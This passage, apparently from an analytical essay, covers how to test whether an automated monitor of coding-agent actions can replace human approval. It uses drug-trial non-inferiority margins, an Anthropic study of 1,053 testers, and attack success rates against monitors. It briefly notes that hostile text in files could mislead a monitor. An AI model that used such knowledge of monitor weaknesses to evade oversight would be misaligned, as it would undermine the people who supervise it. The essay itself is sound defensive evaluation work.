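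Without a monitor, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's automated reviewer, 5.83% did, so M1 for that reviewer is about 13.2 points. If the 720 attempts were independent, its lower confidence limit would be about 9.9 points, and the margin for a replacement that had to keep half the benefit would be about 4.9 points. But the attempts repeated only 72 scenarios, so a careful estimate of M1 would probably be lower.

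Against Anthropic's latest models, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded without a monitor and none succeeded with one. M1, the monitor's entire benefit, is therefore at most 0.09 percentage points. A 1-point margin would be more than ten times that, so a monitor that approved everything could pass. M1 for human review could be measured the same way by adding a group of human reviewers, which this test did not have.

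Live use sometimes provides a group without human review too. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. An evaluator could compare incidents in those sessions with those in other sessions, although people who turn off the prompts probably do different work from those who keep them.

If no true baseline is available, a minimal alternative can be used instead. Axelsson suggests this for therapies that have no convincing placebo, and gives a waiting list as one example. For agent actions, the minimal alternative might be a fixed list of forbidden commands. If people catch 80% of dangerous commands and the list catches 50%, human judgement adds 30 percentage points. The margin should be well below 30 points, since otherwise a monitor could pass without improving on the list.

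Evaluators can't set the margin by guessing. According to the FDA, a margin is difficult or impossible to define if the only evidence of the existing treatment's benefit is clinical impressions. A manager's belief that human approval "catches most things" is the same kind of evidence.

### Whether the old benefit still applies

Using an M1 from earlier studies requires the constancy assumption that the existing method works about as well in the new study as it did in the old ones. Medical progress can undermine this assumption. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in trials run before other effective medicines became standard. Nobody knows whether they help as much when added to those medicines. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (2011) uses the term "placebo creep" for cases where a treatment's advantage over placebo has shrunk over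 time.

Human review can change much faster than that. In Anthropic's study, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose an evaluator measured M1 early in sessions, set the margin at half of it (8.5 points), and then ran the comparison late in sessions. A monitor that caught nothing would be only about 5 points worse than the people, so it could pass.

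A trial's ability to detect a real difference, called assay sensitivity, depends on this assumption. If a drug trial has no placebo group, researchers have to argue from past trials that the existing drug would have beaten a placebo this time too. An international guideline adopted in 2000, which the FDA issued as *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, recommends a three-arm trial where possible, because the placebo group tests that argument directly. It also treats an unusually high or low result for the existing drug as a warning that conditions have changed. Evaluators of review can easily make both checks by running the test environment with no reviewer and comparing the human catch rate with earlier measurements.

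Regulators disagree somewhat about what to do when constancy is doubtful. The EMA draft calls for a stricter margin to compensate for expected violations. The FDA also permits reducing M1, but it discourages automatic discounts such as "take half" and prefers adjustments for specific concerns. For human approval of commands, researchers could calculate M1 from the late-session catch rate if most real approvals happen late in sessions.

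### A margin based on expected harm

A more direct approach is to calculate how much harm a margin would permit. Suppose users have to approve 1,000,000 agent actions a month, and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. That makes 100 dangerous actions, so a 5-point margin allows 5 more misses a month. In general:

extra misses = number of actions × prevalence × margin

The number of additional misses a margin allows depends on the prevalence of dangerous actions, which is often uncertain, but not on how many people were catching before. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the same margin would allow 50 more misses.

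The organisation then has to compare these misses with what the switch saves. If an approval takes 5 seconds and an hour of a user's time costs $100, the switch saves about 1,390 hours, or $139,000, a month. Five extra misses would cancel out that saving if they cost about $28,000 each. If the average miss cost only $5,000, the organisation could lose nearly 28 points of sensitivity before the extra misses cost more than the switch saved. This break-even point is an upper limit on the margin, since the organisation gains nothing by switching there.

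An average can also obscure rare, very large losses. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 missed actions cost $1,000 each and the other costs $20 million. The average is then about $21,000, and the switch still looks profitable. But 5 extra misses a month is 60 a year, which gives about a 6% chance each year of a $20 million loss. A company that could not survive such a loss should not accept this margin.

Separate margins for different levels of harm would deal with this better than a single margin. Anthropic graded actions from 0 (changes that are easy to reverse) to 10 (irreversible company-wide harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code). An organisation could use a similar scale to accept a 5-point loss on actions that a backup can undo and no loss on the most serious ones. The FDA likewise expects a stricter M2 when treatment failure has irreversible results.

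The margin for false alarms has to be calculated separately. A 5-point margin on specificity would let the AI stop about 50,000 more harmless actions each month. If each one took a user a minute to sort out, the extra false alarms would use up 60% of the time saved. A 1-point margin would limit the loss to about 12%.

#### Whether savings can justify a wider margin

Counting savings in this way uses an advantage to justify a wider margin, and the two regulators differ on whether to allow that. The FDA allows a wider M2 if the new drug has an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The EMA draft does not let companies use assumed advantages to widen the margin when they plan a trial. Under the draft, companies should demonstrate the advantages in the trial, and regulators can then weigh them against any loss of efficacy.

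The EMA's caution has some support from cardiology. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* (2021) describes dissolvable stents, which were expected to require a shorter course of anti-clotting drugs and cause fewer late clots. Later experience showed that such expected benefits may be absent, or that the new device may even do worse. Time savings from a monitor are more predictable, but an organisation should still measure them, taking into account the time users spend dealing with blocked actions.

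#### When the right margin is too small to test

A harm-based margin shrinks as volume grows. With 10 million actions a month, a limit of 5 extra misses means a margin of 0.5 percentage points. A paired test with 20% discordance would then need about 62,700 dangerous cases, by the formula in the previous section.

Few organisations could collect that many, so they may be tempted to choose a wider margin that is feasible to test. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014) raises the same concern about drug trials, where researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large studies. The EMA draft rejects this solution and says that if no feasible trial can rule out an important loss, researchers should acknowledge that they can't show non-inferiority to the expected standard.

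### Margins from human variation and from convention

The margin could also be based on how much human reviewers differ from one another, and some tests of AI annotation use a version of this. An organisation that lets any of its trained reviewers handle a case already accepts the gap between the best and the worst of them, so a monitor that performs within that range may seem to add no new risk.

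The argument is flawed because replacing every reviewer is different from assigning a case to one of them. If reviewers' sensitivities range from 70% to 90% and average 80%, a monitor at 70% matches the weakest reviewer, but using it for every case would lower overall sensitivity by 10 percentage points. The method also rewards poor management, because the margin is wider when reviewers are less consistent.

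The relevant variation for a margin is the difference between reviewers' sensitivities, rather than how often they disagree on individual cases. The two reviewers in the sample-size example could disagree on up to 32% of bad cases, but they are equally sensitive, so the relevant difference is zero.

Even that kind of difference depends on the stage of the process. The British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered two screening centres. Human specificity was 93.6% at one centre and 88.8% at the other before arbitration, in which a pair of readers makes the final decision on disputed or recalled cases. After arbitration, it was 96.4% and 96.6%. A margin based on the gap between the centres would be 4.8 percentage points before arbitration and 0.2 after it.

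Many evaluators adopt a conventional figure. The British study used 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity, as other studies had done. A shared figure makes studies easier to compare and gives evaluators less room to pick one that suits them. But conventions differ even when patients' needs don't appear to. In the 1990s the FDA usually accepted a 20-point margin for antibiotics with cure rates between 70% and 79%, while European regulators proposed 10 points whatever the cure rate.

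Axelsson suggests checking any proposed margin against how researchers in the same field treat improvements of that size. If a company advertises a 3-point increase in its monitor's catch rate as important progress, it can't reasonably call a 3-point decrease negligible.

### Absolute and relative margins

An absolute margin is a fixed number of percentage points. A relative margin is a proportion of something, such as the number of catches or misses. The same absolute margin can be strict or lenient depending on how good the human reviewers are, as these calculations show:

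| Human sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity allowed by a 5-point margin | Share of catches lost | Increase in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 100% |
| 80% | 75% | 6% | 25% |
| 48% | 43% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 15% | 25% | 6% |

If excellent human reviewers miss only 5% of problems, a margin of 5 percentage points allows the AI to miss twice as many. The same margin hardly changes the number of misses when poor reviewers catch only 20% of problems, but it can remove a quarter of the benefit of review.

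The 48% row matches the British screening study. Human sensitivity was that low because the study followed women for 39 months and counted cancers found only later. Five points was about 36 of the 723 women with cancer, or about a tenth of those the human readers identified. The margin was much looser on specificity. Human readers recalled 3.5% of the 44,879 women without cancer, and the margin would have allowed 8.5%, or about 2,240 more women. The paper recommends considering separate margins in future. The loose margin didn't affect the conclusion, because both results would also have passed at 1 point.

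MASAI's relative margin of 20% would have allowed interval cancers to rise from the 1.76 per 1,000 women observed under double reading to about 2.11, or 35 more per 100,000 women. Double reading missed 26.2% of cancers in the trial. If the total number of cancers stayed the same, a 20% increase in interval cancers would raise that share to 31.4%, so the margin is roughly equivalent to a loss of 5.2 points of sensitivity.

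Relative margins are usually more reliable than absolute ones when the underlying risk changes. In the FDA's hypothetical example, a drug reduces treatment failures from 80% to 60%, giving an M1 of 20 percentage points. Years later, patients are healthier and only 20% would fail without treatment. If the drug still prevents a quarter of failures, it lowers the rate to 15%, a benefit of 5 points. A 20-point margin would then be four times the drug's effect, whereas a relative margin would shrink in proportion to the effect.

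Real trials sometimes show this pattern. In one placebo-controlled trial, the blood thinner warfarin reduced strokes and related events from 13.3 to 4.1 per 100 patient-years in patients who had recently had a stroke or a temporary blockage. In a trial of lower-risk patients, the rate fell from 5.0 to 1.8. The absolute benefit was about three times as large in the first trial, but warfarin prevented between 60% and 70% of events in both.

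A relative limit on a monitor's misses works well when human reviewers are good, although it can require a very large test. If people catch 99% of dangerous commands, a 20% increase in misses is only 0.2 percentage points. When people catch few dangerous commands, a relative limit on the drop in catches is more protective. An organisation that doesn't know in advance how good its reviewers are can set both limits and require the monitor to meet the stricter one.

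### Gradual loss through repeated replacement

Margins can add up when each new monitor is tested only against the one it replaces. Suppose people catch 80% of dangerous commands and an organisation replaces them with a monitor that passes at a 5-point margin. If it later switches to a cheaper monitor, and then to another, sensitivity can fall to 75%, then 70%, then 65%, even though every monitor passed its test. Medical researchers call this biocreep or, for devices and other technology, technocreep.

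A fall to 65% is unlikely if the tests are sound, because a monitor that is 5 points worse has only a 2.5% chance of passing each time. But in a paired test with about 2,500 dangerous commands, where the two monitors disagree on 20% of them, a monitor that is 2 points worse than its predecessor passes about 92% of the time. Three such replacements would reduce sensitivity from 80% to 74%, which is outside the original margin.

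Poor trial conduct speeds up the decline. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020), if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An inferior treatment may then become the standard for the next trial.

The heart devices in *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* face a similar risk. Trials of stents and valves from different manufacturers often allowed the new device a rate of bad outcomes more than 1.5 times that of the old one. Repeating this over several generations could cause a large loss. AI monitors change faster than stents. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer.

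One remedy is to keep the original comparator. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* proposes testing successive antibiotics against the same high-quality drug. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* (2026) recommends basing margins partly on the reference drug's placebo-controlled trials, rather than only on its result in a later comparison. For monitors, the organisation would test every version against the original human reviewers and apply a single 5-point margin to the total loss.

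This gets expensive because the organisation has to keep paying skilled reviewers for work they no longer do. The reviewers may also lose practice. The organisation could instead save their decisions on a fixed set of cases, but that set will become less realistic as agents change, and its cases may end up in a monitor's training data.

Improvements can also be lost if the comparator stays fixed. Suppose the original human reviewers caught 80%, the first monitor catches 95%, and its successor catches 76%. The successor may pass against the reviewers, even though switching to it lowers the catch rate by 19 percentage points. Each new monitor should therefore be compared with both the original reviewers and the monitor it would replace.

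An absolute floor is simpler. The organisation might require the whole confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 75%, whatever the previous monitor achieved. A monitor with a true sensitivity of 80% has an 80% chance of passing when tested on about 500 independent dangerous cases, and the test doesn't need a human group. However, a floor is only meaningful for a particular set of cases. Easy cases let a weak monitor pass, and adding harder ones can make an unchanged monitor fail. Running an old monitor on each new set helps evaluators tell whether a change in results comes from the cases or the monitors.

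### Who should set the margin, and when

M2 is a judgement about acceptable harm, so different people can reasonably choose different values. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and that the FDA kept its definition in the final version. A more precise definition would probably not have removed the need for judgement.

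The developer of a monitor shouldn't make that judgement alone, because a wide margin makes its product easier to sell. A team that wants its agents to work faster also has a reason to prefer a wide margin. Extra misses may harm others, such as customers whose data an agent leaks. The EMA draft recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where clinical evidence is sparse. For agent actions, the equivalent would be security staff who have dealt with real incidents and representatives of the people whose data or systems are at risk. The developer can still provide information about costs and error rates.

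Anthropic hired other companies to recruit testers and attack its monitor. Outside testing makes the count of successful attacks more credible, but it does not determine how many are acceptable.

Whoever chooses the margin has to fix it before seeing the results, because any result would pass if the margin were wide enough. A written plan should therefore state the margin, the reasons for it, the human comparator, and the cases to which it applies.

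The margin may need to be tightened after the test. If human reviewers do much worse than expected, the planned margin may exceed their whole benefit, and the EMA draft warns that it may then no longer be appropriate. The FDA also accepts that evaluators may have to reduce M1 once they see how well a trial went. But it might accept a drug that narrowly misses M2, such as one shown to keep 48% of the old drug's benefit when the target was 50%. It would not normally accept a drug that misses M1, because such a drug may not work at all.

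### When only superiority is enough

When human review has no reliable benefit to preserve, no margin is defensible, and the monitor should have to outperform people. The FDA's edition of the international guideline applies this rule to conditions such as depression and anxiety, in which effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials. If the existing drug fails to beat a placebo more than occasionally and researchers can't explain why, only a finding of superiority has a clear meaning. The same rule would apply to approval prompts that catch many dangers in one study and almost none in another.

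A superiority result avoids much of the difficulty with M1. The EMA draft points out that such a result depends on neither the constancy assumption nor assay sensitivity. A monitor that catches more dangerous commands than people do in a fair test must be catching some, even if nobody knows how well people performed in the past. It may still catch too few, so an absolute floor on its catch rate remains useful.

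Superiority is also the right requirement when one extra miss could do more harm than the switch does good, as with an agent that can irreversibly delete a company's only copy of its records. If the monitor is much better than the human reviewers, superiority can even be easier to show than non-inferiority at a tiny margin. If the monitor isn't much better, the organisation can keep human approval for those actions and automate the rest. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although its monitor caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did.

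## Which human reviewers the monitor is compared with

An evaluator testing whether a monitor is "as good as people" first has to decide which people to compare it with, and how much time, information and help those people get.

### Five possible comparators

| Human comparator | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Typical reviewers as they now work | Would the switch make review worse than it is today? |
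| Careful reviewers with enough time | Would the monitor match people who really check each case? |
| Experts | Would it match the people best able to recognise a bad case? |
| Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements | Would it match a process designed to correct individual mistakes? |
| The best human process the organisation could buy | Is the monitor the best use of the money? |

Breast screening shows how much the choice of human reviewers can matter. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial AI system on 249,402 mammograms from southern Denmark. Two radiologists had read each mammogram independently, and a third had settled their disagreements. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that its specificity matched the first readers' average. At that threshold,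 the AI caught 62.6% of the 2,033 cancers.

| Human comparator | Human sensitivity | AI minus human (points) | 95% interval | Verdict at a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 63.5% | −0.9 | −3.9 to +2.1 | Non-inferior |
| Second reader | 67.8% | −5.2 | −8.1 to −2.3 | Statistically worse, but inconclusive about the margin |
| Both readers plus arbitration | 74.0% | −11.4 | −14.2 to −8.6 | Worse by more than the margin |

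The margin here is only an illustration, and the intervals don't account for the pairing, which probably makes them slightly too wide. Specificity was between 97.7% and 98.0% in every case, so the better human results did not come from more false alarms. Experience may explain part of the gap between first and second readers, since radiologists with at least ten years of practice did 68% of the second readings but only 12% of the first.

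A stronger AI can pass against all of these comparators. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. At a margin of 5 percentage points, the system was non-inferior to the first reader, the second reader and the final decision on both sensitivity and specificity. The number of extra recalls still depended on the comparator. The system flagged 6.5% of women for recall, which was 1 percentage point more than the first readers (5.5%) and 2.5 points more than the final decisions (4.0%).

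Even if an AI matches an individual reader, the process as a whole may not work as well. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, set an AI's threshold to match the average sensitivity of five radiologists acting as first readers. The AI's sensitivity was 83.6%, against 84.3% for the radiologists, but its specificity was 13 points lower. Other radiologists, who could see the first reader's marks, then made the final decision. Their sensitivity was 90.7% when the first reader was human and 85.2% when it was the AI. One of the five first readers was also much better than the average, with a sensitivity of 89.1% and a specificity of 90.8%.

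Evaluators can deal with this by comparing complete processes. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared two human readers plus arbitration with one human reader and the AI, plus arbitration. For this comparison, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. They corrected some of the AI's false recalls, but also overruled it on some women who were later diagnosed with cancer.

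#### The same people under different conditions

Working conditions can affect human reviewers' performance as much as expertise does. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 AI models the same questions about 960 images. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the models beat the first score, but only six beat the second.

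Reviewers' access to references also affects the comparison. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes an early test of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic AI, on 304 difficult published cases. The AI solved 85% of them and 21 doctors solved 19.9%, but the doctors, all generalists, had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives later results in which doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet search, against 83% for the AI. It also relays the technology site TechCrunch's objection that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams, whereas the doctors in the test were internists and general practitioners.

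### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of its monitor with people approving the actions of a coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

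The monitor judged the same commands, which makes this a paired design. Testers caught 143 of them and the monitor caught 937. Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the monitor allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester catches it | Tester misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor catches it** | 137 | 800 |
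| **Monitor misses it** | 6 | 110 |

The difference in sensitivity is (800 − 6)/1,053, or 75.4 percentage points. The paired formula from the section on the statistical test gives a standard error of about 1.4 points and a 95% interval from about 73 to 78 points. The monitor is far superior to these testers.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Some of this fall may come from differences between testers, since those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

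Many users seem to give commands little attention in ordinary use. They approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March report and 97% in its August one, but their settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every shell command, or every Python or Node program, which is nearly as broad in practice. 62% of users had either turned on the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

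A quarter of sessions start with prompts turned off, and people can't catch a command they never see, so human review may be even weaker in practice than the study suggests. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and users caught 13.6% of them when prompts were on, people would catch only about 10% overall.

### What the study leaves uncertain

The testers were not working on their own projects. Developers who work on their own projects have more to lose and know which files matter, so they might catch more than the testers did. But they might also be less careful, because they have approved thousands of similar prompts without harm and have no reason to think anyone is watching. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

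The commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier for both the testers and the monitor to catch. On subtler commands, the testers' catch rate could fall by at most 13.6 points, while the monitor's could fall by up to 89. The gap is therefore more likely to shrink than to grow on such commands, but it would have to shrink by more than 75 points before the monitor did worse than these testers.

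Anthropic does not state how many different commands the testers saw. If there were nine and each appeared equally often, a monitor that always allowed just one of them would miss 11% of cases, the same miss rate as in the study. Repeating commands also makes the interval too narrow. With 20 different commands and a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same command, the interval would run from about 69 to 82 points. That would still show very clearly that the monitor is superior on those 20 commands, but they would represent only a small part of what an agent can do wrong.

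The comparison also leaves out how often the testers and the monitor blocked harmless commands. This matters because a program that blocked 89% of all commands at random would have had the same catch rate as the monitor. The monitor is very unlikely to be blocking at random, since it blocked fewer than 1% of harmless actions in an earlier test on Anthropic's internal traffic. But judging whether it passes on both measures would require false alarm rates for the testers and the monitor from the same sessions.

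Anthropic was judging its own product. It chose paid testers as the comparator, but could also have included a group of security engineers. The 75-point gap is too large to be explained by minor choices of method, but comparing the monitor with a different group might have produced a very different gap.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. The two studies used different actions, so they do not show that laypeople are better reviewers than professional testers. Still, a monitor that caught half of the bad actions in each study would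 do far better than Anthropic's testers and about 10 points worse than Yan's participants.

Yan also found that those participants refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. An AI check flagged all seven excessive actions, but also 3 of the 11 required ones (27%). The AI was better than people at catching excessive actions but worse at allowing required ones, which shows why false alarm rates matter, although 18 actions are too few for a firm conclusion.

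### When the human comparator is weak

According to Anthropic's figures, human reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, compared with none when there is no review. If a replacement had to keep only half of that benefit, a monitor that catches about 7% would pass. Late in a session, when people catch 5%, a monitor that catches 2.5% would pass. An organisation could truthfully report that either monitor was non-inferior to its reviewers.

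This objection applies to monitors that pass because of the margin, but Anthropic's monitor would have passed without one. It caught 89% of the commands, with a 95% interval from about 87% to 91%. Even if training or better working conditions had raised the testers' catch rate on the same set to 60%, the monitor would still have been 29 points ahead.

However, the result does not show that the monitor matches careful review, because Anthropic did not include a group of engineers who read every command. Since the commands were clearly dangerous, such engineers might catch 95% of them. The monitor's 89% would then be 6 points lower, which is more than a 5-point margin allows.

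In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that the automated check was a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action before approving it. It called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Anthropic kept to this advice in August, after it had seen the testers' results.

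### Why human checking weakens

In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they get used to answering that nothing is there. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in a session, whereas 39% of the actions in Yan's study were excessive. That difference may explain some of the gap between the studies' catch rates, but they differ in too many other ways to be sure.

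Fatigue and habit are the usual explanation for poor approvals, and they may explain why the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%. But even early in a session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had all stayed that alert throughout, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%, so frequent breaks would not have made them good reviewers.

People also check less when the system they supervise is usually right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) summarises the psychological research on this. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found such complacency in experts as well as novices, and training and instruction did little to prevent it. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out four decades ago that as automation becomes more reliable, people step in less often and so have less practice when a difficult case arrives. By this reasoning, improving a coding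 agent could make its human reviewers less able to review its work.

People who are careful in one kind of review are not necessarily careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. An evaluator who recruits people because they review code carefully may therefore get reviewers who approve agent actions without close review about as often as other developers.

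Developers who knew about the risks did not report checking more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often the developers had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action with less scrutiny than other developers did. These survey self-reports can't show that knowing about the risks causes carelessness, but they suggest that warning developers is unlikely to make them check more closely.

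In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners that scrutiny depends on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

The job itself can make good checking almost impossible. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An employer influences all four of the conditions for effective oversight that Faas and colleagues take from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge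 to recognise a problem, control over one's own state (such as not being exhausted), and the motivation to do the job well.

### Measuring and improving human review first

Before an organisation compares a monitor with its human reviewers, it should find out how good the reviewers are and whether they could easily be better. The most direct method is to plant known bad cases, called seeded cases, among ordinary ones. Anthropic's changed prompts were seeded cases, and they were safe because approving one had no effect.

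British breast screening has used something similar for years. Its mammogram readers must regularly take tests called PERFORMS, made up of cases with known outcomes. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compared an AI with human readers on ten of these test sets, each with images from 60 patients, which the humans had completed between 2012 and 2023. The screening programme therefore already had human results for comparison, and they came from its own workforce rather than from volunteers. However, readers know that they are taking a test and that it contains more cancers than usual, so they may be more alert than on an ordinary day.

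Seeding live work with test commands avoids some of this. If reviewers catch about half of the seeded commands, an organisation needs around 385 seeded commands to estimate the catch rate to within 5 percentage points, or about 8 for each of 50 developers. The seeded commands should be varied, for the same reason that a test of a monitor needs many distinct commands. The organisation should also record how often the same people refuse harmless commands, because reviewers who know about the seeding could raise their catch rate by refusing anything unusual.

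Seeding can change the reviewers' performance it is meant to measure. Suppose 1 real command in 1,000 is dangerous and the organisation adds one seeded command to every 100 prompts. Dangerous-looking commands are now about eleven times as common, which may keep reviewers more alert. An organisation that seeds only during a test could therefore overestimate how well its reviewers normally perform. If it keeps seeding afterwards, the improvement would be real, and Ghanem recommends seeding for this purpose. In the research Ghanem summarises, people regained vigilance when the automation's reliability varied.

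Another remedy is to make reviewers form their own judgement before they see a machine's verdict. Zana Buçinca and colleagues, whom Ghanem also cites, found in experiments that this reduces over-reliance. It would help where a person reviews commands that an AI has already rated, but it takes time, so it probably suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of routine ones.

Better prompts may also raise the catch rate. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line summaries of code changes were less likely to let through four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Salerno and colleagues recommend making consequential actions easier to review and showing whether the user can undo them. Neither study tested the effect on the catch rate, so an organisation that adopts these changes should measure it with seeded cases.

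A company that has reviewers write standing rules for an AI assistant just before testing a monitor could unintentionally worsen the human performance the monitor is compared with. Some of Yan's participants first wrote such rules, telling the assistant whether to go ahead, ask first or never act when spending money, sending information, deleting things or reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the excessive actions then came up for approval, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% among participants who had written no rules and had to approve every action. The two groups didn't see exactly the same mix of prompts, because some rules allowed or blocked actions in advance, but those who wrote rules had a higher approval rate for all seven actions.

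### Current practice or achievable practice

The argument for comparing the monitor with current practice is that this is what it would replace. If users catch 14% of dangerous commands and a monitor catches 89%, keeping the users because ideal reviewers might do better would let more dangerous commands run. Careful review of every command is also unrealistic, because a developer who gets 200 prompts a day would need more than three hours to think about each for a minute.

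However, the employer may be responsible for the poor review. If a company sends its staff hundreds of prompts, gives them no time to read them and never shows them what they missed, it sets a standard so low that almost any monitor will look good by comparison. If the company could fix the review cheaply, it has little reason to buy a monitor just because the monitor beats the current review.

A fairer comparison holds the budget constant. In the earlier example, users spent about 1,390 hours a month approving 1,000,000 actions at five seconds each. If specialists cost the same per hour, the same budget would pay for them to spend five minutes on each of about 16,700 actions, or 1.7% of the total. If simple rules could select a group of that size containing 80% of the dangerous actions, and the specialists caught 90% of those, they would catch 72% of all dangerous actions. A monitor that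 caught 50% would be clearly superior to today's users and inferior to the specialists, while one that caught 89% would be superior to both.

Those percentages are hypothetical, and improving human review may be harder than it sounds. Complacency is hard to reduce through training, and Anthropic's testers did badly even when they were fresh. An organisation can test whether improvement is possible by including the improved process in its study as a third group, alongside current reviewers and the monitor. If the improved reviewers still catch little, the case for the monitor becomes stronger, because nobody can attribute its success to a comparison with reviewers the employer had neglected.

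The comparator should be more demanding when more is at stake. For actions that a backup can undo, current human review is a reasonable comparator, provided that the monitor also meets an absolute minimum standard. For irreversible actions, the organisation should compare the monitor with the best human review it could afford. Such actions are usually few, so reviewing them carefully costs much less than reviewing every action that way, and a single miss could outweigh the savings from replacing human reviewers.

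### What to report about the people

Readers of a comparison need to know who the people were and how they worked, but AI researchers often leave this out. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduced tests of AI models on images. Fifty-two had no human score, and another 28 gave a score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Such details can greatly affect human scores. For a test called V*, which asks about small objects in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but participants in the controlled study reached at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions, possibly because they could not zoom in.

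Several reporting standards now ask for this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks AI developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and any important differences between their test and the AI's. A developer with no human comparison has to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks which humans took part, under which conditions, and how the evaluators made the two sides comparable.

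*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI the same instructions, response format and tools. It recommends that the people be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample makes sense for measuring general ability, but not for deciding whether to replace particular reviewers, because the average adult does not do the work those reviewers do, such as approving shell commands.

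Testing the monitor and human reviewers under identical conditions can also be wrong when deciding whether one should replace the other. Anthropic's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the output of those actions, partly so that hostile text in a file cannot mislead it. A user may see that output on the screen as well. Withholding it from the human reviewers would make the test more equal but less realistic. Each side should have the information and tools it has in real use, and the report should state what each side had.

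By these standards, Anthropic's account of its study is fairly informative. It gives the number of testers, how the company recruited them, what they knew about the study and how their catch rate changed during a session. It would be more useful if it also gave how experienced the testers were, how long they took over each decision, how many distinct commands there were and how often the testers refused harmless ones. Another company could then judge how closely its own developers resemble the testers.

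## Deciding which review decisions were correct

Once an evaluator has chosen the human reviewers, someone still has to decide which cases were bad. This decision can reverse the result, because a monitor that catches more bad cases than the reviewers can look worse than them if the evaluator treats the reviewers' own decisions as the correct answers.

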